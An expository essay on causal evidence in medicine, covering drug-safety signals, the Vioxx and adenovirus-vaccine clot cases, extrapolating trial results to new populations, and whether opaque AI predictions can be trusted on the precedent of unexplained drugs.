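Once a drug is on the market, regulators collect reports from doctors, patients and companies who suspect it has harmed someone. The reports don't show how many people took the drug without being harmed, so nobody can calculate a risk from them. Analysts instead check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the drug's reports, which they call *disproportionality*. Here is an invented database of 100,000 reports.

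| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 20 of the 1,000 reports on the new drug (2%) and 495 of the 99,000 reports on other drugs (0.5%). The *proportional reporting ratio* is therefore 2 ÷ 0.5 = 4. A similar measure, the *reporting odds ratio*, is (20 × 98,505) ÷ (980 × 495), or about 4.1.

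*Real-World Data on Severe Cutaneous Adverse Reactions to Drugs* gives a common set of conditions for a signal: at least three cases, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 with a 95% confidence interval entirely above 1, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The new drug easily meets these conditions, with a confidence interval of 2.6 to 6.2 and a chi-squared statistic of about 43.

But the ratio depends on what people choose to report. If a newspaper story prompted doctors to report 20 more cases of liver failure, the ratio would rise to 7.8. If the drug also caused a rash and doctors reported 1,000 cases of it, the ratio for liver failure would fall to 2, although the danger to the liver would be the same. *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* therefore treats such ratios as a source of hypotheses, not as a measure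 of risk or proof of its cause.

Assessors next look at the individual cases. They ask whether the reaction followed the drug after a plausible interval, whether it went away when the patient stopped taking the drug (*dechallenge*), whether it came back when the patient took it again (*rechallenge*), and whether any known mechanism could explain it. These questions work well for a rash but are much less useful for a heart attack, because stopping the drug doesn't undo it and no doctor would try to provoke a second one. For harms like these, researchers usually need a cohort study that compares large numbers of users and non-users, which risks confounding.

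### Single cases that can settle causation

A patient who fell ill after taking a drug might have fallen ill anyway, so most single reports are weak evidence. Aronson and Hauben (2006), in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, describe four kinds of case in which they think a single well-documented report can be enough to show that the drug caused the harm.

- The damage consists of the drug itself, or of something the body has made from it. Some patients on the HIV drug indinavir get kidney stones made of indinavir.
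- The place or pattern of the injury points to the drug, as when a cancer drug leaks out of a vein and damages the tissue around it.
- A test on the patient reproduces the reaction. If doctors suspect that a drug makes someone's skin sensitive to light, they can apply it to the skin, shine ultraviolet light on it, and compare the result with patches that had no drug or no light.
- The product contains a live microbe and the same microbe infects the patient. This has happened with BCG, a weakened bacterium that doctors put into the bladder to treat cancer.

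Aronson and Hauben compare the first kind to catching a culprit at the scene of the crime, but they add that the drug may be only a bystander. For example, a stone containing only a little of the drug triamterene may have started to form for another reason and picked up the drug later. They also accept that single cases can't show how often a reaction happens, so someone still has to study larger groups.

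In these cases, doctors can establish a cause from mechanistic evidence without a control group, which is very rarely possible for benefits. The stone's chemistry shows how it formed and also that the drug made a difference, because a stone made of indinavir can't form in someone who has never taken indinavir. Williamson says his thesis may also apply to claims about single patients, and the stone seems to meet both of its requirements. The skin test is even closer to what Howick wants, because it is a small controlled experiment on one person.

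### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

Heart attacks caused by a drug look like any other heart attacks, so no single case could have shown whether the painkiller rofecoxib caused them. Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx, mainly for arthritis. Older drugs of its type block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so Merck designed rofecoxib to block only COX-2. The FDA approved it in May 1999.

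That year Garret FitzGerald's group at the University of Pennsylvania reported that, in healthy volunteers, drugs that blocked COX-2 lowered the amount of a prostacyclin breakdown product in the urine but left thromboxane largely unchanged. Platelets use COX-1 to make thromboxane, which promotes clots, while blood vessels make prostacyclin, which opposes them. According to the *prostacyclin hypothesis*, lowering prostacyclin without lowering thromboxane would make clotting more likely. But the urine measurement was only a surrogate, and it couldn't show whether anyone would have a heart attack.

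Merck's VIGOR trial, published in November 2000, compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Rofecoxib halved the rate of serious stomach and bowel complications, but 20 patients on it had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. (The published article gave 17, because three had happened after a cut-off date.)

Merck offered another explanation, that rofecoxib might have been harmless and naproxen might have prevented heart attacks. Naproxen also blocks COX-1, and at the trial's dose it keeps platelets from making thromboxane for much of the day, much as aspirin does. VIGOR had no placebo group, so its results alone couldn't distinguish between the two mechanisms.

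Merck's explanation seemed doubtful because, for rofecoxib to be harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does. But the naproxen group had only four heart attacks, and the confidence interval included a reduction as small as about 30%. Naproxen could therefore have been modestly protective, with chance accounting for the rest of the difference. Merck also pooled its other trials and found no more cardiovascular events with rofecoxib than with placebo, though there were few events in total.

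If the naproxen explanation was right, people who took naproxen should have had noticeably fewer heart attacks than people who took no painkiller. In January 2002 a large cohort study from Tennessee found about the same amount of serious heart disease in both groups. Three months later the FDA added the VIGOR results to Vioxx's label, but stated there that their significance was unknown.

The APPROVe trial finally settled the matter. Merck was testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel, and this time it used a placebo.

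| Trial | Daily dose of rofecoxib; comparison | People in each group | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 50 mg; naproxen | 4,047; 4,029 | Heart attacks: 20; 4 |
| APPROVe | 25 mg; placebo | 1,287; 1,299 | Heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events: 46; 26 |

Merck withdrew rofecoxib on 30 September 2004. In APPROVe, the rates were 1.50 events per 100 patients per year on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo, so the drug caused roughly seven extra events a year for every 1,000 people taking it. The harm was not rare, but it went unnoticed because heart attacks are common in people old enough to have arthritis, and a doctor who saw one had little reason to blame a painkiller.

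Later in 2004 Peter Jüni and colleagues combined the rofecoxib trials in the order they became available. In the trials available by the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as patients in the control groups (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.3). Jüni's team also pooled the observational studies of naproxen, which suggested that it reduced heart attacks by about 14%, far too little to explain the VIGOR result.

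Both sides of the philosophical debate can cite this case. The prostacyclin hypothesis predicted the harm before any trial had found it, and was a good reason to run a placebo-controlled trial designed to look for heart attacks. But a different mechanistic argument helped keep the drug on sale for almost four years after VIGOR. This supports Holman's warning about letting companies choose the mechanism, although here the company used a mechanism to explain away a trial result rather than to make up for a weak one.

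### Clots after adenovirus vaccines

Regulators took weeks rather than years to act on the COVID-19 vaccine from Oxford University and AstraZeneca, which uses a modified chimpanzee adenovirus to carry genetic material into cells. About 12,000 people had received the vaccine in the trials reported in December 2020. By the rule of three, a harm that occurred in none of them could still affect as many as 1 in 4,000 people, and the harm that later emerged was many times rarer than that.

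Of about 130,000 people vaccinated in Norway, five health workers fell ill within ten days of their first dose. They had clots in unusual places, in most cases the veins that drain the brain. They also had very few platelets, which is odd in someone forming clots. Three died. Denmark and Norway suspended the vaccine on 11 March 2021, before anyone knew how it might cause this illness.

The combination of clots and low platelets reminded specialists of a rare reaction to the anticlotting drug heparin. In that reaction, antibodies attach to platelet factor 4 (PF4), a protein that platelets release, and the resulting clusters activate more platelets. None of the five Norwegians had taken heparin, but all had high levels of antibodies against PF4. Andreas Greinacher's group in Greifswald found the same antibodies in German and Austrian patients, and researchers in London found them in 22 of the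 23 patients they tested. The usual name for the illness became *VITT*, short for vaccine-induced immune thrombocytopenia and thrombosis.

On 7 April the European Medicines Agency listed the clots as a very rare side effect, and the British authorities advised offering people under 30 a different vaccine. By then Britain had counted 79 cases after about 20 million doses. Six days later, US agencies recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, which is based on a human adenovirus, because of six cases after nearly seven million doses. They lifted the pause after ten days.

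The first suspensions didn't depend on the antibodies, but finding them gave doctors a blood test to distinguish these patients from people who happened to get an ordinary clot after vaccination. Doctors also learned to avoid heparin and give immunoglobulin. A cohort study then found seven cases of clots in the veins of the brain among 281,264 Danes and Norwegians who had received the AstraZeneca vaccine, compared with an expected 0.3. The excess was about 2.5 cases per 100,000 people.

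It took five years to work out how the antibodies arise. They can appear within four or five days of vaccination, too soon for a first response, so *Anti-Platelet factor 4 immunothrombosis*, a review from 2025, concludes that something must have primed the immune system earlier, but says that nobody had identified it. Wang, Schönborn and colleagues (2026), in *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT*, propose that it was an ordinary adenovirus infection. On their account, the illness develops as follows:

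1. A person has antibodies against protein VII, which packs the DNA inside an adenovirus. Part of this protein resembles part of PF4, and both parts carry a strong positive charge.
2. The person also has one of two particular versions of an antibody gene. Of 100 patients with VITT, 99 had one, compared with 20 to 60% of people in general, depending on ancestry.
3. The vaccine stimulates the cells that make these antibodies. As the cells multiply, one of them acquires a mutation that replaces a positively charged building block of the antibody with a negatively charged one.
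4. The altered antibody now binds strongly to PF4 and activates platelets.

Wang and colleagues found the mutation in all 21 patients whose antibodies they sequenced. They then made one patient's antibody in the laboratory and injected it into mice that had been given the human form of PF4. Of the 15 mice, 13 developed clots. When they reversed the mutation, the antibody bound PF4 only weakly, and 3 of 12 mice developed clots.

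These experiments are strong evidence for the last step, because changing a single building block changed the outcome. The evidence for the earlier steps depends more on comparing antibodies from patients. Ordinary mice don't have the human gene, so Wang and colleagues couldn't test whether the vaccine itself produces the antibodies in animals, and they say other factors may also be necessary.

Irsara, Benainouna and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adenovirus B3 Induced VITT*, report a case that fits the account. A 12-year-old boy developed the same illness about a week after the first symptoms of a natural adenovirus infection, and his antibodies had the same mutation. His virus differed from the two vaccine viruses at only a couple of positions in the critical stretch of protein VII, which may help researchers identify which parts to change to make a safer vaccine.

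The gene would be a poor basis for screening. If the overall risk is 1 in 100,000 and 60% of a population carry one of the two versions, the risk for carriers is only about 1 in 60,000. Doctors would have to refuse the vaccine to most people to prevent a handful of clots.

### Whether harms need less evidence than benefits

Denmark and Norway suspended a vaccine on weaker evidence than they would have needed to approve one. Several philosophers think regulators should generally accept weaker evidence of harm than of benefit. Osimani and Mignini (2015) argue in *Causal Assessment of Pharmaceutical Treatments* that an undiscovered risk can always change the verdict on a drug, and that evidence about harms builds up gradually from many sources. Regulators therefore need to know how probable a harm is at each stage, and can't wait for one decisive study.

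Landes, Osimani and Poellinger, in *Epistemology of Causal Inference in Pharmacology*, give a formula for when to act. It compares the value of keeping and of withdrawing a drug, both if the drug causes the harm and if it doesn't. The formula becomes very simple if we count withdrawal as zero. Let B be the drug's benefit over the alternatives and H the damage it does if the suspicion is correct. If p is the probability that the suspicion is correct, keeping the drug is worth B − pH on average, so a regulator should withdraw it once p exceeds

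p* = B/H

A painkiller that is hardly better than its rivals has a small B, so even a modest probability of serious harm is enough to justify withdrawing it. By this reasoning, Merck or the FDA could have acted on rofecoxib well before anyone had refuted the naproxen explanation, at least for patients who had no special need to protect their stomachs.

The answer for the vaccine depended on age. In April 2021 a Cambridge group estimated its effects in Britain over 16 weeks with little virus in circulation. Per 100,000 people in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions to intensive care and cause 1.1 serious clots. If an admission and a clot are equally bad, p* is 0.8 ÷ 1.1, or 73%, but it would be close to zero if another equally effective vaccine were available. For people in their sixties the figures were 14.1 and 0.2, so B is larger than H and they should have the vaccine even if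 it certainly causes clots.

The threshold of evidence for acting on a claim is separate from the threshold for believing it. Williamson allows doctors to take precautions before they have established a cause, and Howick's argument is compatible with this. A regulator could therefore require the same evidence to establish harms as benefits, but act much sooner on a suspected harm than on a suspected benefit.

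The formula also needs a value for p, which Landes and colleagues propose calculating with a network of probabilities. In this network, the causal claim makes various signs of causation more likely, such as a dose-response relationship or the existence of a mechanism, and these signs make particular study results more likely. The network weights each study by its reliability and its relevance to the patients being considered. Landes and colleagues think this also clarifies the dispute between Howick and Williamson, which becomes a question of whether evidence that a drug makes a difference can raise the probability far enough by itself.

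De Pretis, Landes and Osimani (2019), in *E-Synthesis*, apply a version of the network to the disputed claim that paracetamol causes asthma. Laboratory evidence for two possible mechanisms raises the claim's probability from 1% to only 2%, and the statistical studies then raise it to 72%. De Pretis and colleagues offer these figures as an illustration and did not search for studies systematically.

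The mechanisms have so little effect because De Pretis and colleagues assume that even if paracetamol doesn't cause asthma, there is a 50% chance that some pathway leads from the drug towards it. Certainty that such a pathway exists can then raise the probability that paracetamol causes asthma only from 1% to just under 2% (0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99)). If they had assumed a 5% chance, the probability would have risen to 17%. A 50% chance seems reasonable for a vague pathway, since drugs affect so many things in the body, but too high for something as specific as the PF4 antibodies.

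The result also depends on the starting probability. A regulator who starts at 0.1% ends at 20% after seeing the same studies, so with a threshold of 50%, two reasonable regulators would make opposite decisions. They can at least use the network to see where they disagree.

### A false alarm about reserpine

Mechanisms can make a harmless drug look dangerous, just as they made the antiarrhythmic drugs look beneficial. Reserpine was a common treatment for high blood pressure in the 1970s. It raises the level of prolactin, a hormone that promotes breast tumours in rodents, so it was plausible that the drug caused breast cancer. Three studies published in the *Lancet* in 1974, from the United States, England and Finland, agreed with this mechanism. They found that women with breast cancer were roughly two to three and a half times as likely to have taken reserpine as women without it.

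Better comparisons refuted the claim. A study that followed about 2,000 American women with high blood pressure found no excess of breast cancer in those who took reserpine. In 1985 Ralph Horwitz and Alvan Feinstein traced much of the original correlation to the choice of control groups. Some investigators had excluded women with heart and circulatory disease, who were the most likely to take reserpine, from the control group but not from the cancer group. If 8% of all women took the drug and this rule removed half of those users from the control group, the drug would appear to double the odds of cancer even if it had no effect.

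The mechanism was partly right, since reserpine does raise prolactin. But it made a biased correlation easier to believe, and the three studies shared too many weaknesses for their agreement to add much support. Reviewers who took both kinds of evidence at face value would have been more confident that reserpine was harmful than those who looked only at how the investigators had chosen their controls.

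Moving women off reserpine in 1974 might still have been reasonable by Landes and colleagues' formula, because other drugs for high blood pressure were available and the suspected harm was cancer. But if regulators often act on such suspicions, some of the suspicions will be false, as this one was, and some patients will have no good substitute for the drug. Aronson and Hauben note that researchers formally verify only a minority of the reactions first described in anecdotal reports, so a regulator who withdraws a drug at every plausible suspicion may never learn which withdrawals were mistakes.

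## Applying a trial result to different patients

Extrapolation means inferring that a causal relation found in one population holds in another. It can go wrong when a trial leaves out the patients who would be harmed. Benoxaprofen, a painkiller sold as Opren in Britain and Oraflex in the United States, did well in trials of people aged 18 to 65 but killed some elderly patients once doctors were prescribing it. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) give this as an example of failed extrapolation in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*.

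Doctors constantly have to apply trial results to different patients, because trial participants are rarely typical of the patients who will get the treatment. *Efficient transport and generalization of survival treatment effects* (2026) attributes this mismatch to strict entry criteria, differences between people who volunteer and people who don't, and practical limits on enrollment. Howick and colleagues report that investigators sometimes exclude up to 90% of potentially eligible patients. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that the error from this mismatch can be larger than the error from flaws within a study.

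As with tamoxifen, a trial's average result can mislead even about the patients in the trial. In a European trial of surgery to clear a narrowed carotid artery in the neck, slightly more patients died with surgery than without it. But a later analysis found that surgery helped those whose arteries were severely narrowed.

### "It works somewhere" and "it will work for us"

In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2012) argues that a trial supports only the claim that a treatment works *somewhere*, whereas a doctor or government needs to know that it will work *for us*. Her main example is a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, which gave extra food to young children and taught their mothers about nutrition. Malnutrition fell, and evaluators credited nutrition programmes with half to three-quarters of the fall. The World Bank then funded a similar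 project in Bangladesh. Six years later, malnutrition was as common in the project's areas as elsewhere.

According to the usual explanation, families in Bangladesh often fed the child the project's food and gave the child's normal share to someone else. The project also taught mothers, but men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law was in charge of the women's work. These explanations came after the project had failed, and Howick and colleagues warn that acting on them could have backfired, for example if husbands and mothers-in-law had resented being bypassed and mistreated the mothers.

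Cartwright describes the general problem with an equation. Suppose the outcome for each person is

Y = a + bX + W

where X is 1 with the treatment and 0 without it, a is the person's starting point, W covers other causes, and b is what the treatment adds for that person. A trial estimates the average of b. But b depends on *support factors*, the other things a treatment needs in order to work, such as a mother who controls what her child eats or a liver enzyme that activates a drug. The average will be the same elsewhere only if the support factors are equally common there, or by coincidence.

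Guidelines often advise doctors to look for trials in patients similar to their own. *A philosopher's view of the long road from RCTs to effectiveness* (Cartwright, 2011) replies that investigators run trials because they don't know all the relevant factors, which also makes it hard to judge which patients are similar. Similarity also isn't always necessary. The Heimlich manoeuvre clears a blocked airway in almost anyone, because it depends on parts of the body nearly everyone shares. Knowing why a treatment works can therefore justify using it on people very unlike those in the trial.

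### Reweighting the subgroups

If investigators know which support factor matters and have measured it, they can adjust for it. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the basic transport formula:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here do(x) means that everyone gets treatment x, z is a subgroup, the sum runs over all subgroups, and the asterisk marks the new population. To find the treatment's effect in the new population, we apply the formula with and without the treatment and subtract. The result is the average of the subgroup effects, weighted by each subgroup's share of the new population.

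Suppose a drug lowers the death rate by 10 percentage points in patients with some marker and does nothing for the rest. In a population where 80% of patients have the marker, the average benefit is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 points. In a second population, where 20% have it, the average benefit is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2 points. A hospital serving the second population could get the same total benefit by treating only the 20% of patients who have the marker.

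The arithmetic is easy, but it gives the right answer only if the subgroups are the right ones. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply in New York. The response to treatment depends on age, but the investigators recorded only language proficiency, which is correlated with age.

In an invented example, the benefit is 10 points in older people and zero in younger ones. In Los Angeles half the people are older, and 90% of older people but only 10% of younger people are fluent. The trial will then show a benefit of 9 points in fluent people and 1 point in the rest. In New York 70% of people are fluent, so the formula gives 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6 points. The table shows two possible reasons why more people are fluent in New York.

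| Population | Older | Fluent | Estimate from fluency | True benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 50% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| New York, if younger people there are more often fluent | 50% | 70% | 6.6 | 5 |
| New York, if its people are older | 75% | 70% | 6.6 | 7.5 |

The estimate is wrong in both cases, in opposite directions, and the recorded data are the same in both. More participants wouldn't help. Randomisation ensures that the treatment is unrelated to other causes of the outcome, but fluency was not randomised, so the difference between fluent and other people is only a correlation. The investigators need some idea of how the treatment works to choose age instead of fluency. Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that applying a result elsewhere requires knowing the mechanisms by which the two populations came to differ.

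The usual methods assume that investigators have measured everything that both changes the response and differs between the populations. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, call this assumption untestable and show how much a missing factor could matter. In their model, the error is how much the factor changes the treatment's benefit multiplied by how much the factor differs between the populations. If carrying a gene variant raises the benefit by 10 points, and 60% of trial participants carry it but only 40% of otherwise similar patients elsewhere do, the estimate for those patients will be 10 × 0.2 = 2 points too high. For this variant to cancel an estimated benefit of 5 points, its frequency would have to differ by 50 percentage points. Investigators can compare that figure with the differences in factors they did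 measure, although an unmeasured factor may differ by more than any of them.

### The extrapolator's circle

Applying results from animals to people is harder still, because the two differ in so many ways. Inferring that a chemical causes cancer in people because it does in rats assumes that people resemble rats in the relevant respects. In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, the philosopher Daniel Steel asked how anyone could know this without already knowing what the chemical does to people, which would make the rat study unnecessary. He called this problem the *extrapolator's circle*. He added that rats and people always differ in *some* relevant respects, so an argument that required a perfect match would never succeed.

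His solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human mechanism only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. They can often concentrate on the later stages, because an early difference matters only if it changes something further along.

Steel's example is aflatoxin B1, a mould poison that causes cancer much more readily in rats than in mice. Rats, mice and humans all convert it into the same intermediate product. Mice then neutralise this product very efficiently, while rats and humans don't. In rats the product binds to DNA and causes a characteristic mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. Steel concluded that rats were a better guide than mice to what aflatoxin does in people.

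### Three suspected carcinogens

IARC, the cancer agency whose assessments of herbs and mobile phones Williamson used to defend his thesis, regularly makes such comparisons. Williamson describes three in which the mechanism largely determined whether the animal results applied to humans.

IARC judged that benzo[a]pyrene, a chemical that forms when organic material burns incompletely, causes cancer in humans, although it found no human studies that measured both exposure to it and the relevant cancers. It relied on excellent animal studies, a detailed mechanism in animals, and strong evidence that the mechanism in humans was similar. The judgment is slightly less striking than it sounds, because people had mostly encountered the chemical in mixtures such as soot and coal tar, which were already known to cause cancer.

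The citrus oil d-limonene caused kidney tumours in male rats. The damage depended on a protein specific to male rats, so IARC did not extend the finding to humans.

Di(2-ethylhexyl)phthalate (DEHP) softens plastics. By 1982 researchers had established that it causes cancer in animals. In 2000 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) lowered DEHP's cancer rating for humans because the liver tumours in rats and mice seemed to arise through a process it considered irrelevant to people. By 2011 researchers had found other pathways, some of which seem relevant to people, and IARC raised the rating again.

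IARC's task in these cases was to decide whether a substance can cause cancer at all, which is easier than predicting how many people will get it. A doctor usually needs to know how large a benefit is, because it has to outweigh the side effects. Two species, or two groups of patients, might share a mechanism and still differ greatly in how strongly they respond.

### Whether mechanisms can carry the inference

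Howick and colleagues doubt that mechanisms can usually justify extrapolation. Howick's earlier warnings about missed mechanisms and paradoxical effects, in which a drug worsens the condition it is meant to treat, apply here too. For example, a drug may act through an overlooked pathway that bypasses the stages Steel compares. Howick and colleagues also raise two new objections.

- Laboratory findings have their own problem of extrapolation. St John's wort, a herbal remedy, increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids, but in a clinical study it didn't lower the steroid levels that researchers measured.
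- Steel doesn't escape the circle, because his comparison used studies of human metabolism, and once researchers had those, the animal studies were redundant.

Williamson accepts that knowledge of mechanisms is often incomplete, but he replies that researchers can sometimes show that two mechanisms are similar without knowing their details. For example, they can use how closely two species are related, or the fact that the same effect appears in many species. Williamson adds that the results of trials with strict entry criteria are also hard to apply outside the conditions of the study, and that doctors need to understand paradoxical effects to avoid them.

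Williamson has the better argument about the circle. Evidence from humans can be too weak to establish a cause by itself and still be enough in combination with animal studies. Suppose a toxicologist knows that aflatoxin causes cancer in rats but not in mice, and thinks humans are equally likely to respond like rats or like mice. She then learns that humans metabolize aflatoxin as rats do, which she considers four times as likely if it causes cancer in humans as if it doesn't. Her probability that it causes cancer in humans rises from 50% to 80%. Without the animal studies, she could have inferred very little about cancer from the finding about human metabolism. Howick and colleagues object that one of Steel's human studies used only blood samples and measured no clinical outcomes, but this is why it couldn't replace the experiments on rats.

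Williamson is less fair to EBM. He contrasts his view with his own reconstruction of an "EBM-motivated" view, on which a good trial in one population and weaker clinical studies in another are enough. But as Howick and colleagues note, leading supporters of EBM wrote in 1992 that doctors need a sound understanding of disease processes to apply trial results to patients who would not have been enrolled.

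Howick and colleagues also accept some of these inferences. Aspirin helps patients whose stroke came from a blocked artery but may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan shows which kind a patient has had. The liver breaks down benoxaprofen, and liver function declines in frail old people, so Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected that the drug would be dangerous for these patients. Both examples mainly support caution.

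Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, make the general claim that evidence of mechanisms is more reliable for blocking an extrapolation than for supporting one. Maziarz and Stencel make much the same point about repurposed drugs. Even when two populations share a mechanism, something else may cancel its effect in one of them. For example, soldiers on fixed rations lose weight when they exercise more, but people who choose their own meals may offset the exercise by eating more.

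Pérez-González and Iranzo think undiscovered mechanisms are little threat to a negative verdict, because they would have to compensate exactly for the known difference. This is plausible for the size of an effect, but much less so for whether there is any effect, since one other shared pathway would be enough to produce one, as the evidence on DEHP suggested. They do say that a negative verdict means only that the inference is unjustified, not that the substance is harmless. Regulators who forget this could conclude that a substance is safe when the evidence is merely incomplete.

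### Repeating the trial

Researchers can also avoid the inference by running another trial in the new population. A large enough trial can show whether the treatment works there on average, even if nobody understands the mechanism. Similar results across many different populations are also a reason to expect the same result in the next one. But Cartwright points out that this kind of induction needs a large and varied set of trials, some reason to think the pattern will continue, and some idea of how far.

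A trial can need far more patients when the benefit is small. Suppose 40% of untreated patients die, with or without the marker in the earlier example. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 8-point benefit at the usual significance level, investigators need about 560 patients in each group. For the 2-point benefit they need about 9,300. If they repeated the original trial with 560 per group in the population with the 2-point benefit, they would have only about a 10% chance of a significant result, and readers might wrongly conclude that the drug's benefit had failed to replicate. As in the vitamin D example, enrolling only the patients who can benefit would make the trial much smaller, with about 350 per group.

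Repeated trials also can't show by themselves why their results differ. Two populations may differ in the marker, the dose, other drugs and the quality of care at the same time, and nobody assigned these at random. After one trial has shown a large benefit, giving other patients a placebo may also be hard to justify.

Howick and colleagues consider some cheaper options. In an *n-of-1 trial*, a single patient alternates between treatment and comparison in random order, so the result doesn't have to be extrapolated to a different population, but this works only for fairly stable, long-lasting conditions. Pragmatic trials, which admit nearly everyone and imitate ordinary care, reduce the gap between participants and patients, but their results are still averages. Health services could also introduce a treatment gradually and adjust its use as results come in. This might have limited the number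 of deaths from benoxaprofen if someone had examined the results for elderly patients separately.

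## The argument from unexplained drugs to opaque AI predictions

Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without knowing how it steadies a patient's mood. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that doctors may likewise rely on predictions from artificial intelligence (AI) without knowing how it makes them, as long as someone has tested the predictions.

Most of these predictions come from *machine learning*. Programmers give a system thousands of past cases with known answers, such as photographs of healthy and diseased retinas, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the system until its outputs match the answers, without anyone specifying what the disease looks like. The result is often an *opaque model*, which means people can't follow how it gets from input to output or explain it in the terms of the subject. Its designers can read every number in it but can't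 say what any of them has to do with retinas. When they test such a model on cases it hasn't seen, a good score is *outcome-only evidence*, which shows that the model predicts well but not how it does so.

### London's argument

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, published the best-known version of the argument in 2019. It has six premises:

1. Engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they know nearly all the relevant causes. Medical knowledge of causes is much less complete.
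2. Many good medical decisions are therefore *atheoretical* (no theory explains why they work), *associationist* (they rest on observed links between treatments and results) and *opaque* (nobody can fully say how the result comes about).
3. Where knowledge of causes is patchy, careful tests of results are more reliable than theories about how those results come about.
4. Medicine rightly accepts treatments such as aspirin and lithium because of such tests, without waiting for an explanation.
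5. Opaque models are atheoretical, associationist and opaque in much the same way, and people can test them too.
6. Demanding an explanation can mean settling for a less accurate model, which leads to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

London concludes that a blanket demand for explainable AI in medicine is unfounded and could harm patients.

He supports the third premise with some of the failures Howick cites, including radical mastectomy. He adds that about nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development are never approved, although most of them presumably had a theory behind them. He also applies the second premise to doctors' own judgement. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient older or sicker than the trial participants often can't say exactly what the adjustment is based on. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence gives the example of a radiologist who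 can't fully explain how she recognises a malignant tumour.

London doesn't need Howick's whole position in the medical dispute to support the fourth premise, since Williamson accepts lithium too.

London would restrict each opaque model to the tasks for which someone has validated it, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. In his view, developers should test the model on data from several places and find out where it becomes inaccurate. A good test score alone would not be enough for him to support putting the model into use. Before doctors rely on it, a prospective trial should compare it with standard care on clinically important outcomes, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards.

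The precedent remains popular. *The Latent Space Hypothesis* (2025), a machine learning paper, lists anaesthesia, electroconvulsive therapy, the diabetes drug metformin and deep brain stimulation as evidence that testing can justify a treatment nobody fully understands. However, it adds that AI complicates the comparison.

### Three claims about a model

People who call a model "validated" may have any of three claims in mind, and each needs different evidence.

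| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model predicts accurately | A comparison of its predictions with what happened to new patients, preferably in several hospitals |
| Using the model improves outcomes | A comparison of patients whose doctors use it with similar patients whose doctors don't, preferably assigned at random |
| Changing a factor the model relies on would change the outcome | An experiment that changes the factor, or other evidence strong enough to rule out confounding |

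In the notation of the transport formula, accuracy concerns P(y | x), the probability of outcome y among people who have feature x, whereas the claim about changing a factor concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y if someone gave people that feature.

London mentions a model that linked a negative cocaine test in a patient's record with a higher chance of readmission to hospital. The link may help predict who will return, but it doesn't tell a doctor how to prevent readmissions, and nobody would expect altering the test results to reduce them. Doctors might order the test more often for patients they were already worried about.

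This distinction limits what the drug precedent can show. The lithium trials established that taking lithium changes what happens to patients, whereas an accuracy test establishes only that a model's outputs correlate with certain outcomes. The counterpart of a lithium trial is therefore a trial of whether using the model changes what happens to patients. Doctors who have only accuracy figures are closer to the cardiologists who knew that extra heartbeats predicted sudden death and who, acting on that knowledge, prescribed drugs that killed patients.

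### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the 1990s the computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. As he explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract, they planned to treat low-risk patients outside hospital. Neural networks, which are opaque, made the most accurate predictions. But a model made of readable rules had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were *less* likely to die than other patients.

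The pattern was real. Doctors considered asthmatics with pneumonia to be at very high risk and often sent them straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. The neural network had probably learned the same pattern, so the team decided the network was too risky for real patients and used a simpler statistical model.

Acting on an accurate model's predictions could cause deaths, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 pneumonia patients, 100 of them with asthma. All the asthmatics go to intensive care and 5 of them die, though 20 would have died at home. Of the other 900 patients, 99 die. A model trained on these records correctly gives asthmatics a 5% risk and everyone else an 11% risk. If the hospital then sends its lowest-risk patients home, 20 asthmatics will die instead of 5, because the 5% risk applied only to asthmatics in intensive care.

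In lecture slides, Caruana (2017) says that the readable rules were key to finding the problem. He also worries that even if the team could remove the asthma pattern from the neural network, the network might contain other harmful patterns that the rules had missed. The worry was reasonable, because when he and others later trained a more readable kind of model on pneumonia data, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to protect patients. That model was about as accurate as the best opaque ones.

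London thinks instead that the neural network correctly predicted what its data allowed it to predict, which was who would die *given standard care*. Doctors could have used it to find patients who needed more care than they were getting. It could not predict whether any patient would be safe without hospital treatment, because all the recorded outcomes partly reflected the care people had received. On this view, the mistake was planning to use the network for a purpose nobody had validated. Readable rules can encourage the same mistake, because people easily take a plausible association for a cause.

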